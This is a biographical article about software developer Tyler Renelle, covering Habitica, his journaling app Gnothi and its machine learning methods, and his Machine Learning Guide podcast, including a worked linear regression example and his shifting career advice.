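# Tyler Renelle, software developer and host of Machine Learning Guide

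## Web development, OCDevel and the move into machine learning

Tyler Renelle is a web and mobile developer who created the habit-tracking game Habitica and runs a small company called OCDevel. Since February 2017 he has hosted Machine Learning Guide, a podcast for people new to the field. Machine learning means writing programs that find patterns in data and use them to predict or decide, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Renelle came to the field after years of building websites. In DEPT's *Machine Learning*, a podcast interview from about January 2022, he said he was "definitely not the ultra expert" and claimed expertise only in teaching the subject, as someone who had struggled with the change of field.

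Nearly everything on record about Renelle's career comes from him, through interviews on programmers' podcasts, profiles he filled in on developers' sites, and his own web pages. Much of this material is linked by the username "lefnire", which he used on Drupal.org, IRC and Twitter in 2010, and later on GitHub and LinkedIn. Most of the interviews have firm dates, but the DEPT interview and some of the profiles have none, so parts of the chronology are inferred.

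### From PHP to Angular

Renelle studied computer science at college and paid his way by building websites in PHP and ASP, which generate web pages on a server. He described this to Charles Max Wood on My JavaScript Story, a podcast about programmers' careers. Top End Devs' *Tyler Renelle*, a list of his appearances on that podcast network, lists the episode under 13 December 2017. The show notes also include "writing games out of college" and work with content management systems, which let people edit a website without programming. The notes don't include the names of the games or the college, or the year he graduated.

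The earliest dated step is from 2010, when Renelle wrote *Tyler Renelle*, a profile for the DrupalCon conference in San Francisco. In it he said that he had three years' experience with Drupal, an open-source content management system, and was working at the library of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). He was adapting SOPAC, a Drupal add-on by John Blyberg, to show the library's catalogue inside its website. He also had a pet project, an add-on called FillPDF, and did some side work in the web frameworks Rails and Grails. His stated goal in life was to "save the world with Drupal", in the manner of organisations like Amnesty International.

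The PDF work may have turned into a business. An undated profile under the name lefnire on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, describes an "enterprise PDF-creation service" with 1,500 client sites. It also lists Adidas, BigFix and UCSF among the customers for whom Renelle built websites. The PDF service clearly resembles FillPDF, though he did not write there that it grew out of that project. Of the three customers, only UCSF also appears in the 2010 profile.

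His best-known project, Habitica (then HabitRPG), began around 2011. In the Adventures in Angular episode *007 AiA HabitRPG* (2014), Renelle said he first built it in Rails for use on his own computer, with no plan to release it. Then he heard the excitement about Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and wanted to try it, so he rewrote the program in DerbyJS, a young framework built on Node. After Reddit and Lifehacker brought in many new users, Derby could not spread the load over several servers. He rewrote the program again, with Express on the server and Angular, Google's framework for interactive pages, in the browser.

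It was his first Angular project, and he estimated that getting started took about a week. Angular resembled his existing code, which made the move easier, but he said he chose it more because its popularity meant more add-ons and documentation. He half apologised for choosing it on that basis. In 2022 he gave a similar reason for telling beginners to learn Python and ignore other machine learning languages.

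By 2017 he was working as a contractor, and the podcasts that interviewed him introduced him as a Node, Angular, Rails and React developer. He has since left Habitica.

### OCDevel

OCDevel is short for Orange Cat Development, a name Renelle chose because "it just sounded fun", according to an earlier version of the company's home page. There he was described as a full-stack engineer, someone who builds both the part of a program that users see and the part that runs on the server. The page also listed Machine Learning Guide, a second podcast about productivity and health called *Lefnire's Life Hacks*, the journaling app Gnothi, and Habitica, with a note that he was no longer with that company. Given this mix, OCDevel seems to be a label for whatever Renelle is making at the time, more than a firm with one product.

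OCDevel is also a legal entity, or was one in 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *lefnire*, a copy of Renelle's GitHub profile data from April of that year, lists his company as "OCDevel LLC" and his location as Portland, Oregon. An LLC, or limited liability company, is an American business form that separates the owner's personal property from the business's debts.

No founding date for OCDevel is on record, but it existed by 2017, when the notes to Renelle's My JavaScript Story interview linked to ocdevel.com. It could be a good deal older, given how long Renelle had been taking on clients by then. The November 2022 creation date in the same GitHub data is for the account, not the company.

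### The switch to machine learning

Renelle probably began moving into machine learning in 2016. In January 2022 he told DEPT that he had switched "about four or five years ago", which would mean 2017 or the beginning of 2018. But OCDevel dates the first episode of Machine Learning Guide to 1 February 2017, and he must have studied the subject for some time before he began to teach it. Less than six months after that episode, on 18 July 2017, he discussed machine learning on Ruby Rogues, a podcast for Ruby programmers.

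Judging by the notes to My JavaScript Story, Renelle seems to have changed fields partly because web development had stopped surprising him. The notes list React, with the question "is this it?", followed by the problems React had solved and what the next big innovation might be. They also record that he never used his computer science degree as a web developer, whereas AI and machine learning are built on computer science, which would have given him another reason to move. The conversation also covered the philosophy of consciousness and the loss of jobs to automation.

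Renelle explained to DEPT how machine learning differs from ordinary programming. In ordinary programming, the developer writes if-then rules. Renelle said machine learning is for cases without such clear-cut rules. His example was finding Waldo, the character in the striped jumper, in a crowded picture. Image specialists used to design small square patches by hand, perhaps including one that matched red and white stripes, and slide each patch across the picture to see where it fitted. A machine learning program also slides patches across the picture, but it learns from examples what they should look like.

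The program in that example is a neural network, a model made of many small connected units. Each unit does a simple calculation, and training adjusts the units' settings until the network gives good answers. Renelle described the units as copies of linear regression, the textbook method that can predict the price of a house by multiplying features such as its floor area and number of bedrooms by suitable weights and adding the results. He expected experts to be "up in arms" at his simplifications, and this one omits the non-linear function that each unit applies to its result. Without that function, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so the whole network would be equivalent to a single linear regression.

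Renelle pointed out that the mathematics was old and that the change was in data and computing power. A neural network consists of small calculations that can run in parallel, so it suits a graphics card, which has many weak cores, better than a computer's main processor, which has a few strong ones. He dated the take-off to about 2015, shortly before his own move into machine learning.

Renelle switched to machine learning before large language models became common tools, so they were not what drew him to the field. These models, which underlie chatbots such as Claude, are very large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can answer questions or write prose and code. By 2022, language was Renelle's favourite branch of machine learning.

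His first machine learning work on record is typical of a web contractor. In September 2017, JavaScript Jabber's *JSJ 278 Machine Learning with Tyler Renelle* introduced him as someone who had built machine learning backends (the server side of applications) in Python with Flask, a small web framework, and TensorFlow, Google's library for neural networks. No client or product is named. His Stack Overflow profile listed his specialities as time series (data in order of time, such as prices) and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, with language and finance as the main uses. The Bitcoin trading bot he set his listeners as a community project in January 2018 fits these interests.

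Renelle had a computer science degree and a decade of programming experience when he moved into machine learning, which he seems to have largely taught himself. He had to learn the statistics, the new tools and enough of the mathematics, a subject he told DEPT he was bad at. He also told DEPT that he recommended working from the top down, by building an application from ready-made parts, finding the part that falls short, replacing it, and learning only the mathematics that the replacement needs.

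He illustrated this with the book recommender in his journaling app. Ready-made tools could match a journal entry to a book, but he needed his own neural network to learn from a user's thumbs up and thumbs down. Its last layer used softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so they can be treated as probabilities. Renelle argued that nobody needs to study softmax until they have to interpret that layer's output.

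This works for someone who can already build the application. Renelle was more cautious about whether it would get a person hired. In a May 2018 episode, as OCDevel summarises it, he told listeners that most machine learning jobs treated a master's degree as nearly a hard requirement, far more than web development jobs did. He avoided that barrier himself by moving from one kind of contract work to another with his podcast as his credential, so his route doesn't show that the barrier was low.

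### Rocket and DEPT, 2021 and 2022

By late 2021, Renelle appears to have been working within DEPT, a digital agency. DEPT included Rocket Insights, a software firm that did much of its work on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. OCDevel's episode notes from November 2021 to January 2022 describe Renelle "chatting with co-workers" about running machine learning systems and call the guests "expert coworkers at Dept". In the DEPT interview, he called DEPT "our parent organization" and mentioned a project for which he and his colleagues were considering machine learning.

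Renelle spoke as staff rather than as a sponsor's guest, so he most likely had a job at Rocket or a contract close to one. There is no record of his job title or his start and end dates.

The podcast moved to DEPT with him, at least in name. Keegan Sands, who presented the DEPT interview, introduced it as DEPT's own, and Renelle described it as part of "our mutual podcast network". *MLA 016 SageMaker 2* (2021), an episode page on DEPT's podcast site, credits Renelle as creator and host. Amazon Music lists Dept as the publisher of *Machine Learning Guide*. These credits don't establish who owned the show, but Renelle has kept it on his own site throughout, so an agreement to publish under DEPT's name seems more plausible than a sale.

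His client work is not on record, but his episodes from those months suggest what he was thinking about. Within three days in November 2021 he released two on SageMaker, Amazon's set of tools for training machine learning models and putting them online, and one on doing everyday development inside AWS. He told DEPT that he focused on Amazon because he knew next to nothing about the rival services from Google and Microsoft, and was "taking the easy way out". His interviewer described a client's engineer who had moved a whole organisation to Google's cloud. In an episode from late January 2022, Dirk-Jan Verdoorn, a data scientist at DEPT, talked about Kubeflow, an open-source alternative to SageMaker that runs on any of the big clouds. Companies that choose it give up some convenience to avoid depending on a single supplier.

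### Working for himself again

One more episode, on the data platform Databricks, followed in June 2022. The current episode list shows no others until February 2025. It is unclear when Renelle left DEPT, but GitHub data from April 2024 lists him under OCDevel again. There he called himself "an AI developer and language technologist" and said he was the only developer of Gnothi. At the time, the app had one current and one past paying sponsor on GitHub.

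He returned to the podcast with an episode on transformers, the neural network design behind large language models, followed by two on the language models themselves in May 2025. As of December 2026, Renelle describes himself on the OCDevel home page as an "ML Engineer" who makes educational content and reviews "the gear I actually use". The gear includes more than fifty walking pads, which are flat treadmills that fit under a desk. Some of his pages carry a notice that he earns commission on what readers buy.

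Renelle still does engineering work. In July 2026 he published a comparison of six ways to run Qwen3-TTS, an open text-to-speech model, on ordinary processors without a graphics card. He also described how switching to a different Amazon service cut his hosting bill for synthetic speech to between five and seven dollars a month. In October he described a setup in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works through a ranked list of his tasks overnight and leaves a short summary in the morning of what still needs his attention.

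## Habitica and Gnothi, two apps for tracking one's own life

Habitica began as a colour-coded spreadsheet. Renelle told Lifehacker in January 2015 that he had read an article about tracking habits with cell formulas, green for good and red for bad, and had made his own version in Google Docs. He had tried fitness and budgeting apps but never stuck with one for more than a week, and he thought he needed competition or rewards to keep going. Role-playing games, in which players complete quests to build up a character, offer both. According to the notes for his interview on the podcast +7 Intelligence, a bad World of Warcraft habit prompted his attempt at self-improvement.

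When the spreadsheet became too complex, Renelle turned it into a website for himself and a few friends. Partly as a joke to amuse them, he added character pictures from BrowserQuest, Mozilla's open-source browser game. He then decided that making the site a game was a good idea and added health, experience and gold.

### From website to company

In 2012 Renelle saw an article on gamification, the use of game elements such as points and levels to motivate people in ordinary life. He commented underneath that his website did exactly this. He later said that 20,000 people turned up overnight, when he had only just begun to think that more than fifteen might be interested. Reddit users suggested that he raise money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and on 11 January 2013 he opened a campaign with a goal of $25,000. It raised $41,191, according to the Habitica Wiki. The money was for full-time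 work on features such as mobile apps, boss battles and parties (small teams of players). Backers at the top level, $800, became characters in the game.

Siena Leslie found the site during the campaign. She had been using a pen-and-paper version of the same idea to get through her college finals. She began by contributing pixel art, then started managing the volunteers and social media, and Renelle asked her to become a co-founder. Vicky Hsu, a lawyer who had gone to work for a trucking company, answered a request on the site for legal advice. In about 2018, she told Courtland Allen, host of the Indie Hackers podcast, that one of her early corrections was to a copyright notice at the bottom of each user's task page. The notice was pointless because nobody was going to claim copyright in how people worded their chores. Hsu joined full time in late 2013 and became chief executive.

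The company, HabitRPG, Inc., seems to date from 2014, and it renamed the game Habitica in July 2015. In OCDevel's *Gnothi*, a June 2026 blog post, Renelle mentioned that Habitica was once a "DBA" (trade name) under OCDevel, which would make OCDevel older than the company. Habitica is still running, and its Android app had more than five million downloads by November 2026, according to Google Play's *Habitica*.

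No source gives a date for Renelle's departure. In January 2015 he was still speaking for the company about its plans for new mobile apps. In the later Indie Hackers interview, Hsu said she was "sure he still is" a supporter of open-source software, which suggests they no longer worked together. He had probably left by 2017, when he was working as a contractor and had started his podcast, though he could have done both while keeping a role at the company.

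### The reward loop

Players enter their tasks as Habits, Dailies or To-Dos. A Habit is something good or bad that they may do any number of times, a Daily repeats on a schedule, and a To-Do is a single job. Players earn gold and experience when they tick off a good Habit, a Daily or a To-Do. They lose health when they record a bad Habit, such as eating junk food, or leave a Daily undone, but not when they leave a To-Do unfinished. The more often a player records a bad Habit, the redder it turns and the more damage it does.

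A character with enough experience gains a level, which restores its health. If its health runs out, the character dies and comes back with less experience and treasure. Players who fight a boss together have another reason to finish their tasks, because missing one can injure the others' characters.

Players can spend gold on equipment for their character or on custom rewards, which they make up themselves. Someone might set a price of 20 gold for an episode of a favourite series and watch it only after earning the gold. The app can't check that they did the chores or stop them from watching anyway, so this works only for people who keep to their own rules. Renelle promoted custom rewards in a September 2013 post on the HabitRPG blog called "Don't Forget Custom Rewards".

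### Renelle's criticism of Habitica

"Habitica was a mistake", Renelle wrote in the June 2026 post. He said the goal had always been custom rewards, which would take the guilt out of guilty pleasures. But the game came to revolve around digital rewards, and people who had started with trouble with motivation or structure ended up with anxiety. He thinks a reward should be something real that the user chooses, such as seeing friends, reading a chapter, or eating ice cream in front of *Love Island*.

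Renelle was advertising a rival app in the same post, partly to Habitica's own users, so he had a reason to put his case strongly. But the 2013 blog post suggests that he has long preferred custom rewards.

Hsu had defended digital rewards eight years earlier. Like Renelle, she drew on Charles Duhigg's *The Power of Habit*, and she described habit-building as a trigger, a routine and a reward. She thought most gamified apps were rudimentary because they offered only levels or badges. In Habitica, a player might rush through the day's chores to get a new helmet, which is more or less what Renelle now calls chasing the rainbow. Leslie also liked the fantasy, and in 2015 she told Lifehacker how users would celebrate when washing the dishes defeated a necromancer.

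Hsu also acknowledged problems. The team wanted the game to be engaging without taking up too much of people's time, but she thought the most active 1% of users spent four to seven hours a day in the app. Many others had burned out on it because they were bored or had done everything there was to do, and the company was working on new features to win them back. She also told Allen about a novelist who credited Habitica with helping her out of a depressive spell. We can't tell from these accounts how often the app helped people or took up too much of their time.

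Sarah Diefenbach and Annemarie Müssig (2019), in *Counterproductive effects of gamification*, looked for cases in which Habitica encouraged the opposite of the intended behaviour. They interviewed one user in depth, then followed 45 users for two weeks. All 45 experienced such effects to some degree. One of the more common was that Habitica punished users at especially productive times, when they were too busy to tick off their tasks. Fewer users relabelled tasks as good Habits, which have no due date, to avoid punishment. Users who experienced more of these effects tended to find the reward system less appropriate, and the effects helped to predict how their motivation changed.

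This partly supports Renelle, since it shows the game can get in the way of the work. But both examples come from the punishments, which he didn't mention. A player who spent all their gold on ice cream would still lose health for an unticked Daily. The results also don't show that digital rewards work worse than custom ones, or that they cause anxiety.

Lieder, Chen and colleagues, in *Gamification of Behavior Change* (2024), cited the Habitica study as evidence that the app's point system is "actively harmful". That is a stronger claim than the study supports, because users can experience some counterproductive effects and still be better off overall. Their own experiment is more encouraging about points. They built a chatbot that awarded points for drinking water before meals and deducted them for forgetting. To set the points, they modelled the strength of a habit as a number *s* between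 0 and 1:

- Doing the behaviour raises *s* to *s* + α(1 − *s*), where α is the speed at which habits form.
- Skipping it lowers *s* to *s*(1 − α).

In this model, the long-term benefit of doing the behaviour once more is 1 − *s*. A new habit therefore earns the most points, and the reward shrinks as the habit gets stronger. During the 40-day experiment, the 43 people who received these points did the behaviour 14.7 times on average, compared with 11.6 times in each of two control groups. Afterwards, the groups did not clearly differ in how often they did the behaviour or in how strong the habit was.

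So digital points can help while people are receiving them, even if the advantage doesn't last. Renelle's verdict seems too broad for digital rewards in general, and what he wrote about anxiety is his own impression.

### The first Gnothi

Gnothi, Renelle's next tracking app, takes its name from the Greek for "know thyself". It began as an open-source AI journal and served as companion code for his podcast. In the DEPT interview of about January 2022, he explained that it recommended books by comparing vectors for journal entries with vectors for books. He used models from Hugging Face, a library of ready-made language tools, to turn the entries into vectors.

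A text vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close the directions are. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers in the two lists, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

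Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Someone who kept writing about their boss shouting at them might get a recommendation for a book on managing emotions.

This finds books on the right subject, but the user may not like them, so Renelle added a small neural network trained on thumbs up and thumbs down ratings. He wrote it in Keras, a simpler way of using TensorFlow, and compared the recommender to the music service Pandora.

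Gnothi later gained a chatbot that could use past entries as context, according to *Gnothi*, Renelle's Product Hunt launch text for version 1. He reported over 1,000 users. They could also record things like exercise, alcohol, sleep and mood, and the app would guess that day's mood and list what correlated with it most strongly. Renelle wanted to go beyond correlation and find the "first domino", the one thing to change first to improve sleep, for example.

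### Fields, Entries and Stories

The 2026 version has three main parts. Fields are a broader version of Habitica's task lists, with room for data and notes, and users decide which ones the app scores and which it analyses. Entries are journal writing of any kind, from a complaint about work to a poem, and users can discuss them with the AI. Stories combine fields and entries into ongoing fiction about the user's life, in a genre the user picks.

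Renelle's own story is about a mage who sits in a high tower, understanding everything and doing nothing. Missing a morning run loses a point and adds a passage in which the mage stays in the tower instead of taking the path to the valley. Users can change the plot by editing its outline or by asking the AI, in the middle of a diary entry, to kill off a character. Renelle compares Gnothi to a Dungeon Master, the person who runs a game of *Dungeons & Dragons*.

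Gnothi has no swords or shields to buy, though Renelle kept gold as an option for people it helps. His rule for self-tracking is now "Quantify so far as it improves behavior; beyond which, live." Gnothi still has penalties, however, and users may differ on whether a disappointed narrator is easier or harder to take than a loss of health.

### Looking for causes

The new Gnothi also uses a method called PCMCI to look for the factor that sets off the others. Runge, Nowack and colleagues developed the method in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017) for fields such as climate science, where researchers have long records of many measurements but often can't run experiments.

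Suppose that someone often drinks one day, sleeps badly the next, and feels low the day after that. Drinking will correlate with low mood two days later, even if it affects mood only through sleep. PCMCI deals with this in two stages:

1. For each thing tracked, it starts with the recent past of everything tracked as possible causes. It drops any that show no correlation, then any whose correlation disappears after allowing for the strongest remaining candidate, then the two strongest, and so on. Drinking should drop off the list for mood once the method allows for sleep.
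2. It then tests each possible link while holding constant the likely causes of both the cause and the effect. This helps with things that change slowly, such as a mood that lasts for days, which can otherwise seem related just because each day resembles the one before.

What remains is a graph in which drinking affects sleep and sleep affects mood, so drinking is the first domino.

Runge and colleagues tried the method on 468 months of climate data. Sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific affect air temperatures in British Columbia, but not the other way round. Simple correlation suggested an influence in both directions, while PCMCI found the correct direction. When they added seven artificial variables with no effect on the Canadian temperatures, a method that controlled for everything at once now detected the real link only 40% of the time, compared with over 80% for PCMCI.

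A diary is harder to work with. The method suits records with at least a few hundred observations, or most of a year of daily tracking. It also assumes that the data include every common cause. If a stressful job leads someone both to drink and to sleep badly, and they don't track stress, the graph may wrongly show drinking as the cause of the bad sleep. Links can also appear by chance. Ten Fields make 90 possible one-way links between different Fields at each time delay, so at the usual 5% significance level, about four or five would appear even if no Field affected another.

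The original method also finds only delayed effects, so with one record a day it would miss the effect of a morning run on that afternoon's mood. In *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, Runge (2020) extended the method to effects within the same time step and called the new version PCMCI+. Renelle wrote only "PCMCI", so Gnothi may or may not include this extension. The app passes a short text about its causal findings to the story, so a mistaken link could end up in the plot.

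### Matching people with groups

Gnothi's groups are Renelle's replacement for guilds, the social spaces that Habitica removed in 2023. Members can share entries, Fields and stories, and appear as characters in each other's fiction. To suggest groups, Gnothi averages the vectors of a user's entries, does the same for each group's members, and ranks the groups by the cosine similarity between the two averages.

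Real text vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how this works. Say the first number stands for gardening and the second for chess. A user with one entry about each, (1,0) and (0,1), has an average of (0.5,0.5). The similarity with a mixed group at (1,1) is:

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) / (√0.5 × √2) = 1

With a gardening group at (1,0), it is:

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) / (√0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.71

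The mixed group ranks first, although one of the user's two entries matches the gardening group perfectly. Averaging also makes this user look the same as someone who writes only about chess in gardens. Similarly, a group with equal numbers of gardeners and chess players would look like a perfect match, even if no member cared about both.

Matching works even less well for interests a user writes about less often. With nine entries about gardening and one about chess, the average is (0.9, 0.1), and its similarity to a chess group at (0, 1) falls to about 0.11. Gnothi could avoid much of this problem by sorting each user's entries into topics and matching each topic separately. Averaging is simpler and probably works well enough for people who mostly write about one thing.

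### From open to closed source

Renelle used to be a keen advocate of open source, in which anyone can read and reuse a program's code. In 2015 he said that HabitRPG would not have survived without its community's contributions. OCDevel's *Welcome to Gnothi on GitHub!*, the introduction to the code for the first Gnothi, also praised open source as a way to make the technology accessible and invited readers to help improve it.

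The 2026 version is closed source. Renelle wrote that he had wanted to keep it open "with all my heart", but that "exposure is half the battle" in security. As OCDevel describes the privacy terms, requests to the language models go through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, where no human is involved and the data is not retained. Renelle asked users to trust him, adding that his own entries are in the app too, so he has as much to lose as anyone.

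The usual reply is that a secure system should stay secure even when attackers can read its code, and that open code lets outsiders find mistakes and check the developer's promises. Renelle has a point that publishing code can make an attacker's work easier, especially when one person has to fix every flaw. But hiding the code also keeps users from checking how the app handles very private writing.

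Even with open code, users still couldn't be sure that the server was running the published version. The promise of no retention covers only the requests to the language models. Gnothi still has to store the journal so that users can return to it.

Sharing adds another risk, because Gnothi can use private entries that a partner shares with a user to give the partner's character more depth in the user's story. Renelle wrote that the user will never learn the details in those entries. That depends on the language model keeping them out of the story, and a reader who knows the partner well might still guess some of them.

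## Machine Learning Guide as an audio course

Before Gnothi became a closed-source product, its code was teaching material for Machine Learning Guide. The podcast is a course, unlike the many technology podcasts that carry news or interviews. Renelle mostly speaks alone, and each episode builds on earlier ones. He calls it a syllabus because the episodes explain the main ideas and refer listeners to books and online courses for the details.

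### Listeners and format

Renelle described two common kinds of listener in OCDevel's *MLG 001 Introduction* (2017), which he seems to have re-recorded in 2021. Managers and executives want to know enough to choose technology for a project or to talk with their data scientists. Other listeners want to change careers, as he did.

Renelle chose audio because people can listen while they run, clean or commute. In OCDevel's *MLA 004 Study Tips* (2018), he named studying on a treadmill as one of the two habits that had helped him most. The other was spending about 20% of his study time on hard material and 80% on material of medium difficulty.

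Renelle called audio "an inferior medium" for teaching machine learning in OCDevel's *MLG 005 Linear Regression* (2017). He therefore keeps a list of books, videos and courses on his website, in his recommended order. He used to read out his recommendations at the end of each episode, but by 2021 he had moved them all to the website so that he could change them without re-recording episodes.

Machine Learning Guide wasn't the first machine learning podcast, although Renelle called it that when speaking to DEPT. He immediately remembered another, by a professor whose teaching he found too mathematical. His notes for episode 1 list TWiML and AI, the O'Reilly Data Show and Talking Machines for news and interviews, and Linear Digressions, Data Skeptic and Learning Machines 101 for other topics. OCDevel revised that page in 2021, but the list probably dates from the launch because it appears beside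 a plan for future episodes. Renelle may have been the first to offer beginners a full course in sequence, although Learning Machines 101 might also have a claim to that.

By late 2026, the show averaged 4.9 out of 5 from 788 ratings on Apple Podcasts, though ratings don't measure how many people listen.

### A lesson about house prices

Episodes 4 and 5 are typical of the course's teaching. Both are about predicting house prices in Portland, Oregon, a stock example in the field. A Stanford lecturer, for instance, used Portland prices that a teaching assistant, Dan Ramage, had collected.

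In OCDevel's *MLG 004 Algorithms* (2017), Renelle divided machine learning into three steps: predict, measure the error, and train. In his example, a program starts with a spreadsheet of houses whose prices are known. It uses linear regression to predict each house's price as a weighted sum of the house's features. It then compares the prediction with the real price and adjusts the weights, changing them more when the error is larger.

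Once trained, the program can price a house it has never seen. Renelle imagined an estate agent quoting the program's price to a couple, who haggle it down by $30,000. The agent enters the real price, and the program adjusts its weights again. Learning from each new example is called online learning.

Episode 5 adds the mathematics. To keep it simple, Renelle used only one feature, the floor area *x*. The predicted price is then a straight line:

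*h*(*x*) = θ₀ + θ₁*x*

He compared the first round to a set of flashcards, with the floor area on the front and the price on the back. The program knows nothing yet, so it guesses $20 for a house of 900 square feet, then turns the card over and finds $200,000. The cost function combines all these misses into one number. For *m* houses with real prices *y*, it is:

cost = (1/2*m*) × Σ(*h*(*x*) − *y*)²

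Squaring the errors stops guesses that are too high from cancelling out guesses that are too low. To lower the cost, the program uses gradient descent, which works out the slope of the cost and moves each weight downhill:

- θ₀ becomes θ₀ − α × the average of (*h*(*x*) − *y*)
- θ₁ becomes θ₁ − α × the average of (*h*(*x*) − *y*) × *x*

Here α is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step.

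Suppose a 1,000-square-foot house sold for $200,000 and a 2,000-square-foot house sold for $300,000. In thousands, the sizes are 1 and 2 and the prices are 200 and 300. Both weights start at 0, and α is 0.1.

1. Predict: both predictions are 0.
2. Measure the error: the errors are −200 and −300, so the cost is (200² + 300²) / 4 = 32,500.
3. Train: the average error is −250, so θ₀ becomes 0.1 × 250 = 25. The average of error times size is (−200 × 1 − 300 × 2) / 2 = −400, so θ₁ becomes 0.1 × 400 = 40.

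The program now predicts $65,000 and $105,000. Both are still much too low, but the cost has fallen to about 14,063. After many more rounds, both weights get close to 100, and the line passes through both houses. With real data, no line goes through every point, so the cost never reaches zero.

The units strongly affect the result. If the sizes were in plain square feet and α stayed at 0.1, the first step would take θ₁ to 40,000, and the program would predict a price of about $40 billion for the smaller house. Renelle left the learning rate to the course he recommended and returned to feature scaling a year later, in episode 28.

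For listeners without a screen, Renelle described the houses as a football-shaped cloud of dots on one table and the cost as a bowl on another. As a dot moves down the inside of the bowl, the line on the first table turns until it runs through the middle of the football. He also read out the formulas, but told listeners to let them go "in one ear and out the other".

He made at least one mistake that could confuse a beginner. He described θ₀ as the average price of a house in Portland, the answer you would give if you knew nothing about the house. In the example above, the average price is $250,000, but θ₀ is near $100,000 because it is the price the line gives for a house with no floor area. The two would match only if the programmer subtracted the average size from every house's size. Renelle also said that θ₀ was where the line crosses the *x*-axis. The current notes on Apple Podcasts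 have the right axis, the *y*-axis, but keep the comparison with the average.

### Building first or studying first

Five years later, Renelle recommended top-down learning in an interview with DEPT. He said beginners should start building with Amazon's ready-made tools, which would get them about 80% of the way, and "punt for as long as you can" on the mathematics. His interviewer, Matt Merrill, pointed out that web developers also build on libraries without knowing every detail of how browsers and servers communicate, though they need to know some of it.

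In episode 5, Renelle "assigned" listeners Andrew Ng's machine learning course on Coursera and warned that without it they wouldn't have enough of the fundamentals. He had put off the course himself because he preferred books. After many textbooks, videos and podcasts, he took it, finished in three weeks, and decided that avoiding it had been "a big mistake".

Both times, Renelle was telling people not to study mathematics for years before they start, since Ng's course includes programming exercises and teaches the mathematics along the way. The current notes for episode 8 suggest giving mathematics about one day a week. The two pieces of advice differ on whether a beginner should take a course before building anything. By 2022 a programmer could summarise an article with one line of code, which may be why Renelle had become more relaxed about this.

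Top-down learning works only if people notice which part of their program is failing. A broken web page is usually obvious, but a bad model can look good. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 card payments are fraudulent. A model that labels every payment honest is right 99% of the time and catches no fraud. Someone who has never heard of recall, the share of real cases that a model finds, might accept the 99%. Renelle covered recall in episode 15, and it seems worth learning before building a model, even for people who leave the calculus until later.

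### From 2017 to 2025

OCDevel lists eleven episodes between 1 February and 8 March 2017. Renelle then slowed to roughly one every two or three weeks as he moved from simple methods to neural networks and language, reaching image recognition by the end of October.

On 26 January 2018, Renelle gave listeners a project to work on together, a Bitcoin trading bot. According to OCDevel's *MLG 026 Project Bitcoin Trader* (2018), he chose trading because it illustrates decisions that a machine learning engineer has to make. One is whether to use supervised learning, where the program learns from examples with known answers, or reinforcement learning. A supervised program could learn to predict the next price, but somebody would still have to decide when to buy. With reinforcement learning, the bot could use its profits and losses to learn when to buy and sell.

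Another decision was which type of neural network to use. An LSTM processes prices in order and stores information about earlier ones, while a convolutional network detects patterns in a stretch of prices, much as it would in a picture. The bot also gave listeners practice with hyperparameters, the settings a programmer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Renelle covered them in the next two episodes. He no longer maintains the bot, and the episode is now marked "no longer relevant" in the notes, which direct listeners to Gnothi.

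In May 2018 he started Machine Learning Applied, a series on tools and careers that was available only to listeners who paid to support the podcast. He had made it free by the time he re-recorded the introduction. The series ran until November 2018, and the episode list has no further entries until October 2020. In October and November 2020, Renelle covered language libraries, clustering and cosine similarity, much of which he also used in the first version of Gnothi.

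ChatGPT made language models famous during the podcast's next long gap, from June 2022 to February 2025. Renelle released two episodes on these models in May 2025. The second covers in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the user's request. Unlike in the house-price lesson, the model's weights don't change. The episode also covers retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents, often by cosine similarity, and gives them to the model along with the question.

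The numbering also has gaps because Renelle has removed some old episodes. MLA 004, which included the treadmill tip, is missing from the November 2026 list.

### Advice on degrees

Renelle's advice on whether to get a master's degree changed within fifteen months. In OCDevel's *MLG 006 Certificates & Degrees* (2017), he said that a strong portfolio could get an applicant past a job advert that asked for a master's. He meant a portfolio of large projects running on a cloud service, rather than a small program that recognises cats. He compared this to web development, where employers had asked about his past work and never about his education.

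Renelle called his view of online certificates "hearsay", based on talks with recruiters and posts he had read, and promised to redo the episode when he had learned more. He had already worked in machine learning, but had been "grandfathered into the position" without having to compete for it. He planned to build a portfolio, apply for jobs, and get a master's only if that didn't work.

In OCDevel's *MLA 001 Degrees, Certificates, and Machine Learning Careers* (2018), Renelle reported that none of his direct job applications had led to an interview. Recruiters told him this was because he had no master's degree. All his machine learning work had come from people who heard on the podcast that he was looking for work. He still thought a portfolio was vital, but he now told listeners to get a master's as well. He recommended Georgia Tech's online master's in computer science, which cost about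 $7,000, and said he would take it himself when he had more time.

He had better evidence the second time, though it was still only one person's job search and what recruiters told him. In the 2021 introduction he was more encouraging again, saying that he had found work in the field with only a bachelor's degree and that this showed people could teach themselves. He didn't mention that he had got the work through the podcast, which most of his listeners couldn't do.

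In the revised notes for MLG 006, OCDevel refers readers to MLA 001 and warns that entry-level hiring has become harder. But it also advertises a newer, AI-generated course as a way into the field with "no grad school required".

### Episodes written by AI

In November 2026, OCDevel labeled ten episodes, MLA 014 and MLA 022 to 030, as written by AI and read by a clone of Renelle's voice. They cover deployment, coding agents, AI agents in general, jobs, and image, video and audio generators. None of the theory episodes has this label.

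Renelle discloses this in the episode list, the notes, and the show's description on Apple Podcasts. Each of these episodes also opens with a spoken notice, which in MLA 030 is "AI wrote the script, and you're hearing an AI clone of my voice."

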